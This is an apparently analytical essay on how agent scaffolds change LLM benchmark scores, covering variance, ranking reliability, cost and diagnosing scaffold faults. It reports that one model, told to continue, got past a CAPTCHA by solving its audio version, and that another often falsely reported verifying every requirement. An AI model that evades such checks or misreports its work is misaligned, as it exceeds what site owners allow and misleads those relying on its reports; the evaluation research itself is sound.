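Claude leads GPT by 7.94 points in OpenHands and trails it by 30.16 in PI, a swing of 38 points between two open scaffolds. If every task were a coin toss, the noisiest possible case, one score on 63 tasks would have a standard deviation of 6.3 points, and a swing calculated from four such scores would have a standard deviation of 12.6. The observed swing is three times that, so chance is a poor explanation for it. But Claude's lead in OpenHands is only five tasks (36 against 31), which chance could easily produce. The gap between the models almost certainly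 depends on the scaffold, but it is less certain that Claude is really ahead in any of the four scaffolds.

Li and colleagues do not calculate Zhang and colleagues' ratio, but their published scores on Terminal-Bench 4 give an average scaffold variance of 39.2 and an average model variance of 328.3, or a ratio of 0.12. Scores vary far more between models than between scaffolds, mainly because Kimi and DeepSeek solve so few of the tasks. For Claude and GLM alone, whose averages over the four scaffolds are within two points of each other, the ratio is 3.1.

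The table adds the other two benchmarks and the eight models that *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) accessed through their providers' services. Only the first ratio is published, and the others come from applying the same formula to published scores.

| Grid | Average scaffold variance | Average model variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 3 models, 3 scaffolds | 18.5 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
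| Li and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 4, 5 models, 4 scaffolds | 39.2 | 328.3 | 0.12 |
| The same, with only Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 | 61.6 | 19.8 | 3.1 |
| Li and colleagues, TUA-Bench, 5 models, 4 scaffolds | 14.3 | 14.9 | 0.96 |
| Li and colleagues, ALE-CLI, 5 models, 4 scaffolds | 16.9 | 16.1 | 1.05 |
| Yao and colleagues, 8 models, 7 scaffolds | 4.3 | 4.5 | 0.96 |

A ratio like this describes one set of models, scaffolds and tasks. It can't show whether scaffolds matter more than models in general, because an evaluator can raise or lower it greatly by adding a weak model or a weak scaffold. Publishing the table of scores is more useful, since readers can pick out the rows and columns they care about.

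The two main grids also differ in how much of the scaffold effect is shared across models, which the ratio doesn't show. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, most of the effect helps every model: the variance of the column means is 16.7 and that of the interaction is 1.8. On Terminal-Bench 4, the corresponding figures are 5.8 and 33.4, although chance could account for up to half of the 33.4. Li and colleagues' scaffolds are about equally good on average but suit different models. Choosing among finished scaffolds is more like this case than like Zhang and colleagues', where each scaffold is an improved version of the last.

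A vendor's own agent was not always the best scaffold for its model either. Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI but was 7.94 points behind OpenHands on Terminal-Bench 4. Codex never gave GPT its highest score. The best scaffold changed from one benchmark to another for every model except Kimi, which did best with openJiuwen on all three. However, openJiuwen had an advantage on two of the benchmarks, where the team added a component that shows the model how much time it has left.

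### Studies with smaller or mixed effects

The largest published effects are usually ranges, meaning the best score minus the worst. Zhang and colleagues cite Epoch AI's newsletter as reporting differences between scaffolds of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified. On the 50 tasks of SWE-bench Verified Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% under SWE-agent and 34% under HAL's general scaffold. These gaps are too large to be chance. But a range can only grow as someone tries more scaffolds, and one broken pairing of model and scaffold can make it large, so it is a poor guide to how much an ordinary change of scaffold would affect the score.

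*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared three scaffolds that developers already use (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands), given nearly the same instructions. Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 attempted 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro with each scaffold. Qwen solved 48%, 50% and 50% of the tasks, and MiniMax 38%, 46% and 46%. The largest gap, 8 points, has a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 18. With only 50 tasks, the results are compatible both with no effect and with one as large as Zhang and colleagues found.

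Yao and colleagues ran ten models under seven scaffolds, including Codex and Claude Code, on a much larger set of 274 office and software tasks, once each. For nine of the models, the average score, which gives partial credit, differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points between the model's best and worst scaffolds. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, a small model that the team ran on its own machines, scored 65.1 under OpenCode and 25.9 under Goose. The share of tasks with full credit varied more than the average score, by up to 13.5 points for GLM-5.3.

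Yao and colleagues also tested whether matching scaffolds to models improves results on new tasks. They used some of the tasks to pick the best scaffold for each model, then compared these pairings with a single scaffold for all models on the remaining tasks. This is a stricter test than picking the highest score from a table, because the highest score is partly due to luck. Matching changed the average score by at most 0.14 points in either direction, but raised the share of tasks with full credit by about 2.6 points. Much of the apparent fit between model and scaffold therefore did not carry over to new tasks, at least in the average score.

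Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, with five models making three attempts at each question. The scaffolds were the ReAct agent that comes with Inspect's version of the benchmark, one that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that wrote a plan and then carried it out. Before collecting any data, Starace published his hypotheses, including a prediction that the gap between scaffolds on the easier questions would be at least 10 points for some model. He found a gap of 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5.

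His largest gap is 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. A software fault broke many of the Claude models' attempts under the two planning scaffolds, and the gap falls to 14 points if those attempts are counted as failures instead of left out. The ReAct agent also had different tools, with a web browser in place of a search tool. The experiment therefore can't show whether the gap comes mostly from the tools, the fault, or the loop. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus scored almost the same under both (83.7% and 82.4%). Haiku's scores under those two scaffolds differ by 26 points on the harder questions, which is much better evidence that the loop itself can matter.

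Ndzomga (2026), which Starace cites, examined 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict, but the models' ranking stayed stable. This fits the grids above. Models usually keep their order under any reasonable scaffold if their scores are far apart, but may not if their scores are close.

### How far a ranking of models can be trusted

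Only the interaction between model and scaffold can reorder the models, so the scaffold variance overstates the risk to a ranking. A better measure is the share of the model variance that persists when the scaffold changes, calculated as the variance of the row means divided by the average model variance. This share is roughly 0.24 in Zhang and colleagues' grid and 0.90 in Li and colleagues' Terminal-Bench 4 grid. A single scaffold would therefore be nearly useless for ranking the models in the first grid. It would be good for ranking those in the second overall, but not for ranking Claude against GPT, because the 0.90 comes mostly from the gap between strong and weak models.

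Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, develop this idea with generalizability theory, a method from psychological measurement. They analysed 29,923 attempts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, with t tasks and s scaffolds, they define

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(rest)/(t·s)]

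V(model) is the variance in the models' underlying ability, and the other terms are sources of error. Some models happen to be good at the chosen tasks, some happen to suit the chosen scaffolds, and the rest is mainly luck. Hardy and colleagues estimate these variances on a log-odds scale rather than in percentage points, so that scores near 0% or 100% do not distort them.

As the number of tasks grows, two of the error terms shrink toward zero, but V(model × scaffold)/s does not. If V(model × scaffold) is as large as V(model), reliability with one scaffold cannot exceed 0.50, however many tasks the evaluator adds. The limit rises to 0.67 with two scaffolds and 0.80 with four.

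Hardy and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. Reliability for ranking models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 across HAL's nine benchmarks, and adding infinitely many tasks would raise it by at most 0.097. On Online Mind2Web, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. For ranking complete agents, where a good match between model and scaffold counts as part of the agent's ability, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 on the same benchmarks. HAL's results are thus much better suited to comparing finished agents than to comparing models.

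They also estimated how well two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree on the order of the models, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The estimate was highest for CORE-Bench Hard (0.852) and lowest for Online Mind2Web (0.151). The low value makes sense because the two web scaffolds on that benchmark favoured different developers' models, but its 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577. HAL used only two or three scaffolds on each benchmark, which is too few to estimate agreement precisely.

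Across all nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found it about equally likely that models or scaffolds had the larger consistent effect. But they estimated an 84% probability that scaffolds have more influence than models on which tasks an agent solves. Two scaffolds with equal scores may therefore succeed on quite different tasks, so someone interested in one kind of task should look at the results for that kind.

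### Whether stronger models depend less on the scaffold

Some evidence suggests that stronger models depend less on the scaffold. Among older Claude models, the gap on SWE-bench Verified between a scaffold with editing tools and the shell-only mini-SWE-agent fell from 10.4 points to 5.6 as the models improved. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores had scores that varied less between scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), or −0.67 without Qwen. But the share of tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol earned full credit still varied by 9 points, even though it had the highest average score of the ten models.

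Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold and concluded that the prediction failed. On the harder questions, without the broken attempts, the gap was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. Those gaps include the ReAct agent, which has different tools. Between the two scaffolds with identical tools, the gap was 26 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus, as Starace predicted. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was at least as strong as Opus on these questions, had a gap of 11 points in the same comparison. The results therefore support the prediction more than Starace concluded, but it doesn't hold for every model.

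In Li and colleagues' results on Terminal-Bench 4, the weakest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, solved at most 6 of the 63 tasks, so its score had little room to vary. It varied by only 6 points across the four scaffolds, while Claude Opus 5's score varied by 27, which looks like the opposite of the prediction. On TUA-Bench, where every model solved between half and two thirds of the tasks, Kimi's score varied by 14 points, Claude's by 7 and GPT's by 5.

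A scaffold can change the result only on tasks that the model might either solve or fail. Few tasks are like this when a model fails or solves nearly everything. This would explain why stronger models look less sensitive to the scaffold on a benchmark they have almost mastered and more sensitive on a hard one. Evaluators of frontier models mostly use hard benchmarks because easy ones no longer separate the models, so they have little reason to expect that better models will make the choice of scaffold unimportant.

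### The effect on cost

Scaffolds often change the number of tokens a run uses by a larger factor than they change its score. The most extreme figure comes from *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, where OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose (with Qwen, for example, 1.15 million versus 28,000). The average number of turns was similar, so the difference would have to come from the amount of text per turn.

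The factor of 40 is probably too high. Goose's figure works out to about 750 tokens per turn, which is hard to believe because the scaffold has to send the instructions and the record with every call. Goose reports only one total, while the totals for the other two scaffolds include cached text, which the provider stored from earlier calls. The paper lists differences in counting among the possible causes. Providers also charge less for cached text, so the ratio of token counts can be much larger than the ratio of costs.

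Bills are a better measure, and Li and colleagues checked theirs against the provider's records. Some of their results on Terminal-Bench 4 are below. The last column is the total bill divided by the number of tasks solved.

| Model | Scaffold | Pass rate | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | PI | 60.3% | $4.66 | $7.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 55.6% | $4.61 | $8.30 |
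| GPT-6 Astra | DSH | 52.4% | $19.94 | $38.08 |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenHands | 57.1% | $12.93 | $22.63 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 49.2% | $12.38 | $25.17 |
| Claude Opus 5 | PI | 30.2% | $20.28 | $67.24 |

With GPT, DSH cost more than four times as much as PI and solved five fewer tasks. DSH made 11,879 model calls, compared with PI's 2,560, and sent six times as much uncached text. PI was cheap with GPT but expensive with Claude, so cost, like the score, depends on the combination of scaffold and model.

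Yao and colleagues found differences of a similar size. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the Nanobot scaffold cost 2.97 times as much as OpenClaw and completed fewer tasks. A model with cheaper tokens can also cost more per correct answer. On GAIA's easier questions, Starace paid $0.44 per correct answer for Claude Sonnet 4.6 under ReAct and $0.24 for Opus 4.7. Sonnet's tokens are cheaper, but it used more of them and got fewer answers right.

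A more elaborate scaffold does not have to cost more. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, running all three models cost $71 with H₁ and $67 with H₂, because H₂ sends shorter prompts. H₃ cost $78, about a tenth more than H₁, and scored ten points higher on average.

### The smallest grid worth running

Zhang and colleagues call for testing at least two models on each of at least two scaffolds, with the same tasks, environment, model settings and stopping rules in every combination. The scaffolds should differ in a way that could plausibly affect the score, such as how they shorten the record or report errors. They should also be ones that someone would use, since a deliberately poor scaffold would inflate the effect.

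The number to look at in a grid this small is the change in the gap between the models:

D = [B(M₁, H₁) − B(M₂, H₁)] − [B(M₁, H₂) − B(M₂, H₂)]

If D is near zero, the gap is about the same under both scaffolds. For Claude and GPT under OpenHands and PI, D is 7.94 − (−30.16) = 38.1. The grid's two scaffolds are too few to give a useful estimate of scaffold variance in general.

Each cell needs at least two runs. D combines four scores, so its standard deviation is twice that of a single score. If one run of the full SWE-bench Verified has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, D's is 3.0 with one run per cell and 2.1 with two. With two runs, an evaluator could detect a D of a little over 4 points. On the 50 tasks of SWE-bench Verified Mini, D would have to reach about 13 points to be detected, even with two runs per cell. An evaluator can therefore use a small benchmark to detect a serious mismatch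 between a model and a scaffold, but not to rule out a moderate one.

The cost varies widely with the tasks. Zhang and colleagues report $216 in model fees for their grid. At Li and colleagues' prices, testing Claude and GPT each under both OpenHands and PI costs about $2,700 for one run of 63 tasks, or $5,400 for two. If that is too expensive, Hardy and colleagues' results suggest cutting tasks before dropping the second scaffold, as long as enough tasks remain to limit noise. For claims about agent tasks in general, they recommend spreading the tasks over several benchmarks. They project that 14 tasks from each of HAL's nine benchmarks would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

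With more than two models, it is safer to start by running them all under both scaffolds on a small sample of tasks than to run them all under one scaffold and take only the leaders to the second. In Li and colleagues' grid, GPT and GLM are the two leaders under PI on Terminal-Bench 4. Taking only those two to OpenHands would exclude Claude, which scores 30.2% under PI but 57.1% under OpenHands. A model that does far better under one scaffold should stay in the comparison, whatever its rank under the other.

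## Detecting scores that are too low because of the scaffold

Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on Terminal-Bench 4 under PI and 57.1% under OpenHands. Without the OpenHands score, the PI score would not look suspicious. An evaluator who runs only one scaffold has no second score for comparison but can still check the trajectories. If the model submitted a wrong fix after seeing all the relevant errors, the scaffold may not have contributed to the failure. If a command hung until time ran out, the attempt is weak evidence about the model.

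Li and colleagues read the trajectories of ten pairs of runs on Terminal-Bench 4. In each pair, the same model attempted the same task once under OpenHands and once under PI. They coded 192 responses to visible failures such as error messages. The models began 180 of these without a prompt from the scaffold. They most often diagnosed or patched the fault, which worked in 116 of 133 cases. In this small sample, models repaired most visible errors, so a scaffold does the most damage when it hides an error or ends the attempt before the model can respond.

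### Tool formats, missing errors and early stops

OpenHands' editor requires the new content of a file as an argument, and Kimi K3 often left it out. OpenHands ends a run when the agent keeps repeating the same failing action. This rule ended 55 runs across Li and colleagues' three benchmarks, and in 48 of them Kimi was repeating the edit call without the new content. On one payments-system task, Kimi finished its design but then sent the faulty call four times, and OpenHands ended the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed under PI and openJiuwen.

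Kimi made 282 attempts under OpenHands, and the rule ended about one in six of them. If the attempts it ended had earned Kimi's average score under openJiuwen, Kimi's overall score under OpenHands would have risen by about 9 points, more than half of the 15-point gap between the two scaffolds. This is a rough estimate, since Kimi may have got stuck on harder tasks than average. Kimi avoided the problem in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

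One sign of a badly matched tool format is a series of nearly identical rejected calls. Another is a call to a tool the scaffold doesn't have, like the apply_patch calls that gave Mavrin the clue about gpt-oss-120b.

PI's shell has no default time limit, so a command that never finishes also never returns an error. Thirty-four PI runs on TUA-Bench and Terminal-Bench 4 hung this way. The last entry in such a trajectory is a command without a result.

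One of Li and colleagues' cases shows how much a time limit on shell commands can matter. Kimi had to move a text box in an image, and it ran a script in GIMP, an image editor, without the line that closes the program. GIMP then waited for more input. Under PI, the attempt hung until the 40-minute deadline and produced no file. Under openJiuwen, Kimi made the same mistake, but the shell stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi realized that the script had never quit, found that GIMP had already saved the image, checked it and passed. It was partly lucky that the file existed, but under PI Kimi had no chance to look for one. GPT-6 Astra sets its own time limit on 56–67% of its shell calls under PI, which may be one reason PI suits it.

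A scaffold can also end an attempt that was only interrupted. If a reply reaches the cap on output length, PI ends the run, while openJiuwen keeps the partial reasoning and asks the model to continue. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them went on to earn some credit. This problem shows up in a trajectory as a last message that breaks off or describes a next step that the model never takes.

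Asking an agent to continue can raise its score, but sometimes through behaviour that a company might not want in its product. On one TUA-Bench task, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, and handed it to the user under three scaffolds. PI and DSH ended the run there. openJiuwen twice sent its standard message to continue, and the model installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version and completed the task. An evaluator who adds such a message should allow the agent to report that a step needs a person.

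### Lost context and small budgets

An agent that has lost part of its context may reread files, repeat searches or contradict something it found earlier. The prompts often show the cause, such as a note marking the missing text or a summary that leaves out the relevant finding. The trajectory has to include the prompt for each call, since the model's replies alone don't show what was in its context.

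*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of Yuj, a coding scaffold. The control sends the full record at every call and ends the attempt when it no longer fits the context window. The other configuration starts shortening old tool results once the prompt reaches half the window. It keeps the newest four results complete and only the beginning and end of older ones, halving the length allowed for a result each time its age doubles. In one run, a result was eventually cut from 26,684 characters to 512. This configuration also detects repeated or stalled work and prompts the model to try something else, and it guards against a few predictable mistakes in commands.

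Lewis tested the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks in two configurations, using the same weights and a 480-second limit per attempt in both.

| Context window (tokens) | Solved by the control | Solved with shortening and stall detection |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

In the smallest context window, Qwen solved 34 tasks only with the new configuration and 5 only with the control. That net gain of 29 tasks is about half of the 59 Qwen had lost by working in a small window instead of a large one, though Lewis ran the window sizes at different times. The new configuration also helped three other open models without retuning, including Devstral, which went from 22 solved tasks to 53.

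The control puts the model at a disadvantage because it stops when the context is full, where many scaffolds would summarise. In the smallest window, Qwen took twice as many turns under the new configuration, so some of the gain must come simply from letting it work for longer. The result applies most directly to scaffolds that also stop when the context is full, as Inspect's ReAct agent does by default. Lewis tested the changes together, so the gain can't be attributed to shortening alone. Lewis also ran each task only once in each configuration.

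The gain disappeared in the largest window on SWE-bench Verified. It also disappeared on SWE-bench Pro, where the control solved 101 of 316 tasks and the new configuration solved 99. On FeatureBench, the new configuration still passed more of the required tests (30.7% against 23.9%), but each configuration completely solved only five tasks. Lewis used small, compressed open models, while current frontier models often have windows of several hundred thousand tokens or more. In Li and colleagues' runs, openJiuwen had to compress Kimi's context in only one of 63 attempts on Terminal-Bench 4. Lost context is therefore unlikely to explain a frontier model's low score on these benchmarks, unless the scaffold's context limit is much smaller than the model's. Zhang and colleagues' most elaborate scaffold had such a limit, of 32,000 tokens.

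A step, time or token budget is too small if agents are still making progress when it runs out. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. To check its token budgets, METR (2026) plots the score at each level of token use and counts every attempt still running at that level as a failure. A curve that is still rising at the limit, or that rises suddenly just before it as agents rush to submit, suggests that more tokens would help. Claude Opus 4.5 showed no clear plateau under Claude Code with 8 million tokens, so METR raised the budget to 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed. Such a curve is a reason to test a larger budget, but it does not prove that the old one was too small.

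An attempt can also reach a limit because of another problem, such as the model getting stuck in a loop. Epoch AI allows 2 million uncached tokens and 20 million cached ones per attempt on SWE-bench Verified, and has seen models reach these limits only when something had gone badly wrong. A larger budget would only make those attempts more expensive.

### Conflicting instructions and the wrong interface

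Many scaffolds carry instructions written for interactive use. Vendors design Codex and Claude Code for people who watch the agent and answer its questions, but nobody does this during a benchmark run. METR found that GPT-5 under Codex often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted. This does no harm if the work is complete, but an agent that stops halfway through to ask permission will fail the task.

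Instructions about method can also conflict with what the task needs. Claude Code's prompt includes an instruction to use to-do lists for long tasks. In one of METR's runs, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR suspects that the model tends to avoid unticking finished items. The prompt may have strengthened this tendency. One trajectory isn't enough to tell, but rerunning the same tasks several times without the instruction could show whether it did.

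A model may also do badly because the scaffold reaches it through the wrong API. When a model is served from a custom address, OpenHands caps each reply at about 16,000 tokens by default. Li and colleagues raised the cap to 128,000 before testing, since a reasoning model can use up 16,000 tokens before it acts. The clearest sign of such a cap is that replies all end at the same length. Other signs of an API problem are tool requests that arrive as ordinary text, reasoning that is missing from the next prompt, and reasoning that stays the same length at every effort setting, as happened with gpt-oss-120b on Amazon Bedrock.

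Connection faults can also make a model look weak. Errors in the provider's stream cut off replies in 25 of Kimi's 62 recorded PI runs on Terminal-Bench 4. Li and colleagues count these as cases where the scaffold failed to recover. That is reasonable for a test of the complete agent, but Kimi's 11.1% score under PI would be a poor estimate of the model's ability.

### Models trained with one scaffold

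Developers train models for agent work partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks under a scaffold and becomes more likely to repeat the actions from successful attempts. The model can learn that scaffold's tool names, message formats and ways of submitting work, along with more general skills. Even when an evaluation runs every model under an identical scaffold, that scaffold may therefore be more familiar to some models than to others.

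*Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this effect can be. Its system trains a model under an existing scaffold, without changing the scaffold's code, by recording the traffic between the two. The team trained four copies of the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B, each under a different scaffold, and tested each copy on SWE-bench Verified under the scaffold it was trained with.

| Scaffold | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
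|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |

The model already did well under Qwen Code, which comes from its own developer, but it could solve hardly anything under Codex before further training. Xu and colleagues attribute the poor results to Codex's unfamiliar tool calls, context rules and way of submitting a patch. Testing the model only under Codex before that training would have underestimated it by about 30 points.

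The model trained under Codex was not tested in the other three scaffolds, so the experiment doesn't show that learning one scaffold makes a model worse at another. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) offers closer evidence. It argues that high scores on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, depend largely on training with one fixed scaffold. According to Li and colleagues' summary, agents trained under a minimal scaffold got much worse when the tools changed.

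Training a model with several scaffolds may not solve the problem. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, tried this with Qwen3-8B and four scaffolds. Reinforcement learning raised the average score under those four by less than one point and produced no significant gain under a fifth scaffold not used in training. The average score ranged from 2.1% under Aider to 9.3% under OpenHands. These scores are so low that a stronger model might respond quite differently. But according to Le and colleagues, Kimi K3's developer also varied the scaffold during training, and Kimi still did much better under openJiuwen than under OpenHands or PI.

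A developer's own agent often isn't the best scaffold for its models, as Li and colleagues' results for GPT-6 Astra under Codex showed, so fit with training isn't all that matters. In the main test by Yao and colleagues, the best scaffolds for the three OpenAI models were OpenClaw, Goose and Claude Code, while Codex was best for both DeepSeek models. Codex came first for two of the three OpenAI models on 26 further tasks with images and other media, but 26 tasks with one attempt each can't settle much. Familiarity with a scaffold is probably an advantage that other features, such as a prompt written for interactive use, can outweigh.

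A low score under a common scaffold therefore needs more checking when the model's developer trains with very different tools. It is useful to run the developer's agent on the same tasks. A much higher score is a reason to examine the common scaffold, but a score that is no higher doesn't rule out a scaffold problem, because both scaffolds may have the same flaw.

### Evaluators who checked their own scaffolds

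An early check of this kind comes from MLE-bench, OpenAI's benchmark of 75 machine-learning contests from the website Kaggle. An agent's score is the share of contests in which it would have won a medal. In *MLE-bench* (2024), Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o under three open scaffolds to choose one. AIDE, which was built for Kaggle contests, won medals in 8.7%, more than the general-purpose MLAB and OpenHands. *AutoMLGen* (2025) lists the rates as 8.6% for AIDE, 5.1% for OpenHands and 1.3% for MLAB. *AIDE* (2025), by the scaffold's own developers, reports that the other two tended to stop early or had trouble improving on their first solutions.

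GPT-4o is long out of date, so these figures don't show how well current models perform. Researchers were still using the benchmark in October 2025, when *AutoMLGen* compared its own agent with ten others on it. By then, they were using it to compare scaffolds as much as models.

In December 2025, the HAL team found a larger problem with its score for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard. It had tested the model under its specialist scaffold, CORE-Agent, and published a score of 42%. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, then told the team that the model did far better under Claude Code. The team confirmed this and published the comparison in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

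| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | almost 10 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Under CORE-Agent, the newer Opus appeared worse than the older one. The HAL team suggests that the 4.5 models may be better tuned to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Neither explanation easily accounts for Sonnet 4, an older model that also gained 14 points. Testing Opus 4.5 under CORE-Agent without the detailed instructions would distinguish between the two explanations better than these scores can.

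Reading the remaining failures also uncovered faults in the grader. It had rejected correct answers over tiny rounding differences and reasonable readings of unclear questions. Correcting these faults raised the score from 78% to 95%. Few of them were noticeable when the best agents solved about 20% of the tasks, because those agents seldom got far enough to trigger them.

METR, by contrast, found no statistically significant difference when it compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex. It uses two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, for most of its measurements. ReAct is a simple loop. Triframe has several copies of the model propose actions and others rate them, then runs the highest-rated one. METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 under ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 under Triframe and Codex. It then resampled its results many times to see how often each scaffold would score higher.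 Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

To be fair to the vendors' agents, METR read the trajectories from tasks on which they did much worse than its own scaffolds. It found that the grader had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and regraded them. METR also concedes that its connections to the two products are rough, and that a prompt telling the agents not to give up early might help. The specialised GPT-5-Codex model might do better under Codex than GPT-5 did, although METR doubts that it would more than double the time horizon.

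METR's result gives no reason to think that its published figures for these two models are far too low, but vendor agents may still make a difference elsewhere. CAIS found that Codex added between 4 and 15 points to the scores of OpenAI's later models on SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are closer to the ordinary programming that OpenAI designed Codex for.

On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI changed the scaffold, environments and token limits it uses for SWE-bench Verified, then tested the main models again. It reports that performance rose significantly, and its default graph now leaves out all earlier results. Because Epoch AI made all three changes at once, the results don't show how much of the rise came from the scaffold.

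The new version gives every model a shell, a file editor in Anthropic's format and a patch tool in OpenAI's. Other developers often adopt one of these formats, so most models should have at least one familiar tool. This seems a better fix for mismatched tools than a separate scaffold for each model, because all the models still run under the same conditions.

### Finding and repairing the faults

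An evaluator can look for these faults before the final run by testing every model on development tasks of the same kind, which won't count towards the score, and reading the failures. If there are too many to read, a simple program can pick out attempts that end with an unanswered command, a rejected call or a reply cut off by the length limit. The evaluator still needs to read a random sample of the other failures, because the program can only detect the kinds of fault it was written to find.

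The next step is to sort the failures by cause. The way an attempt ends is often not enough to identify the cause, because either the scaffold or the model can produce the same ending.

| End of the attempt | Points to the scaffold if | Points to the model if |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated rejected calls | The error message didn't name the mistake | The message was clear and the model ignored it |
| A command that hung | The scaffold set no time limit | The model saw a timeout and ran the command again |
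| Files read again and again | The scaffold had removed the contents from the context | The contents were still there |
| Budget exhausted | The agent was making progress | The agent was going round in circles |
| A false report of success | The scaffold had hidden an error | The model had tested the wrong thing |

Li and colleagues found many failures of the last kind that were caused by the model. In 35 of its 45 failures on Terminal-Bench 4 under openJiuwen, Kimi ended by reporting that it had verified every requirement. One of these tasks required it to reproduce a games console's video output exactly. Kimi compared one frame of its output with a different frame of its own reference and took the match as proof. When the scaffold asked it to check again, it spent seven more turns repeating the same faulty comparison. Attributing even this failure to the model is provisional, because Kimi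 passed the same task under DSH.

Some failures are caused by both the model and the scaffold, as when Kimi left out the argument and OpenHands ended the run. The only way to find out whether a reasonable change to the scaffold would let the same model succeed is to make the change and run the task again.

Repairs to the scaffold should remove obstacles without giving away how to solve the tasks. A time limit on commands, a clearer error message or a retry after a lost connection would help on any task, but advice on how to fix a Python import might help only on the benchmark. In a fixed-scaffold comparison, every repair has to apply to every model. SWE-bench's maintainers follow a similar rule for mini-SWE-agent and record the changes under a new version number.

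After repairing the scaffold, the evaluator has to rerun all the development tasks, including those that passed before. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 20 tasks and fails ten. If the evaluator reruns only those ten, about five will pass even if the repair did nothing.

Differences between single runs of two scaffolds can be due to chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that, on 45 hard tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model altered 26%. Tasks that one scaffold won in the first run also did not tend to go to it in the second. These results seriously challenge explanations of a scaffold's advantage that rely on a few pairs of trajectories, including the explanation by Li and colleagues, who ran each task once. They are less of a problem for identifying faults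 with a visible mechanism, such as a command that hangs because the shell has no time limit.

The share of changed outcomes gives a usable estimate of the noise. If two runs of the same setup disagree on a share f of n tasks, the standard deviation of one run's pass rate is roughly

√(f / 2n)

With 60 development tasks and f = 13%, the standard deviation of a single run's score is 3.3 percentage points. If the evaluator averages four runs before a repair and four after it, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages is 2.3 points, so a gain of less than about 5 points could easily be chance.

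*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) uses such a threshold in an automated version of this procedure. The procedure sorts failures into groups, including friction from the scaffold, poor control of the attempt, and limits in the model's planning. It repairs the scaffold on 48 development tasks, checks the result on 72 others, and treats any change below 0.035 in the average score of four runs as noise. It accepted ten edits in 13 rounds with one small model and three edits in five rounds with another.

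An evaluator working by hand could decide in advance to stop when two repairs in a row gain less than 5 points and a fresh sample of failures contains no new scaffold fault, or when a fixed budget runs out. The evaluator should report which of these happened. A repair can be worth keeping even if it gains less than 5 points. A missing time limit, for example, is a fault even if it affects only one task, and many such faults are too rare to change the score on a small development set.

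### Why a score that stops rising is not a ceiling

Two faults can affect the same attempts. Suppose a model sends malformed edit calls and the scaffold has no time limit on commands. If most of the failing tasks involve both faults, repairing only one barely raises the score, and an evaluator who tests each repair separately may give up on both. Yao and colleagues found something similar in their trajectories, where agents corrected a failed tool call but still left the work unfinished. Testing a group of plausible repairs together, then removing them one at a time, guards against discarding useful repairs.

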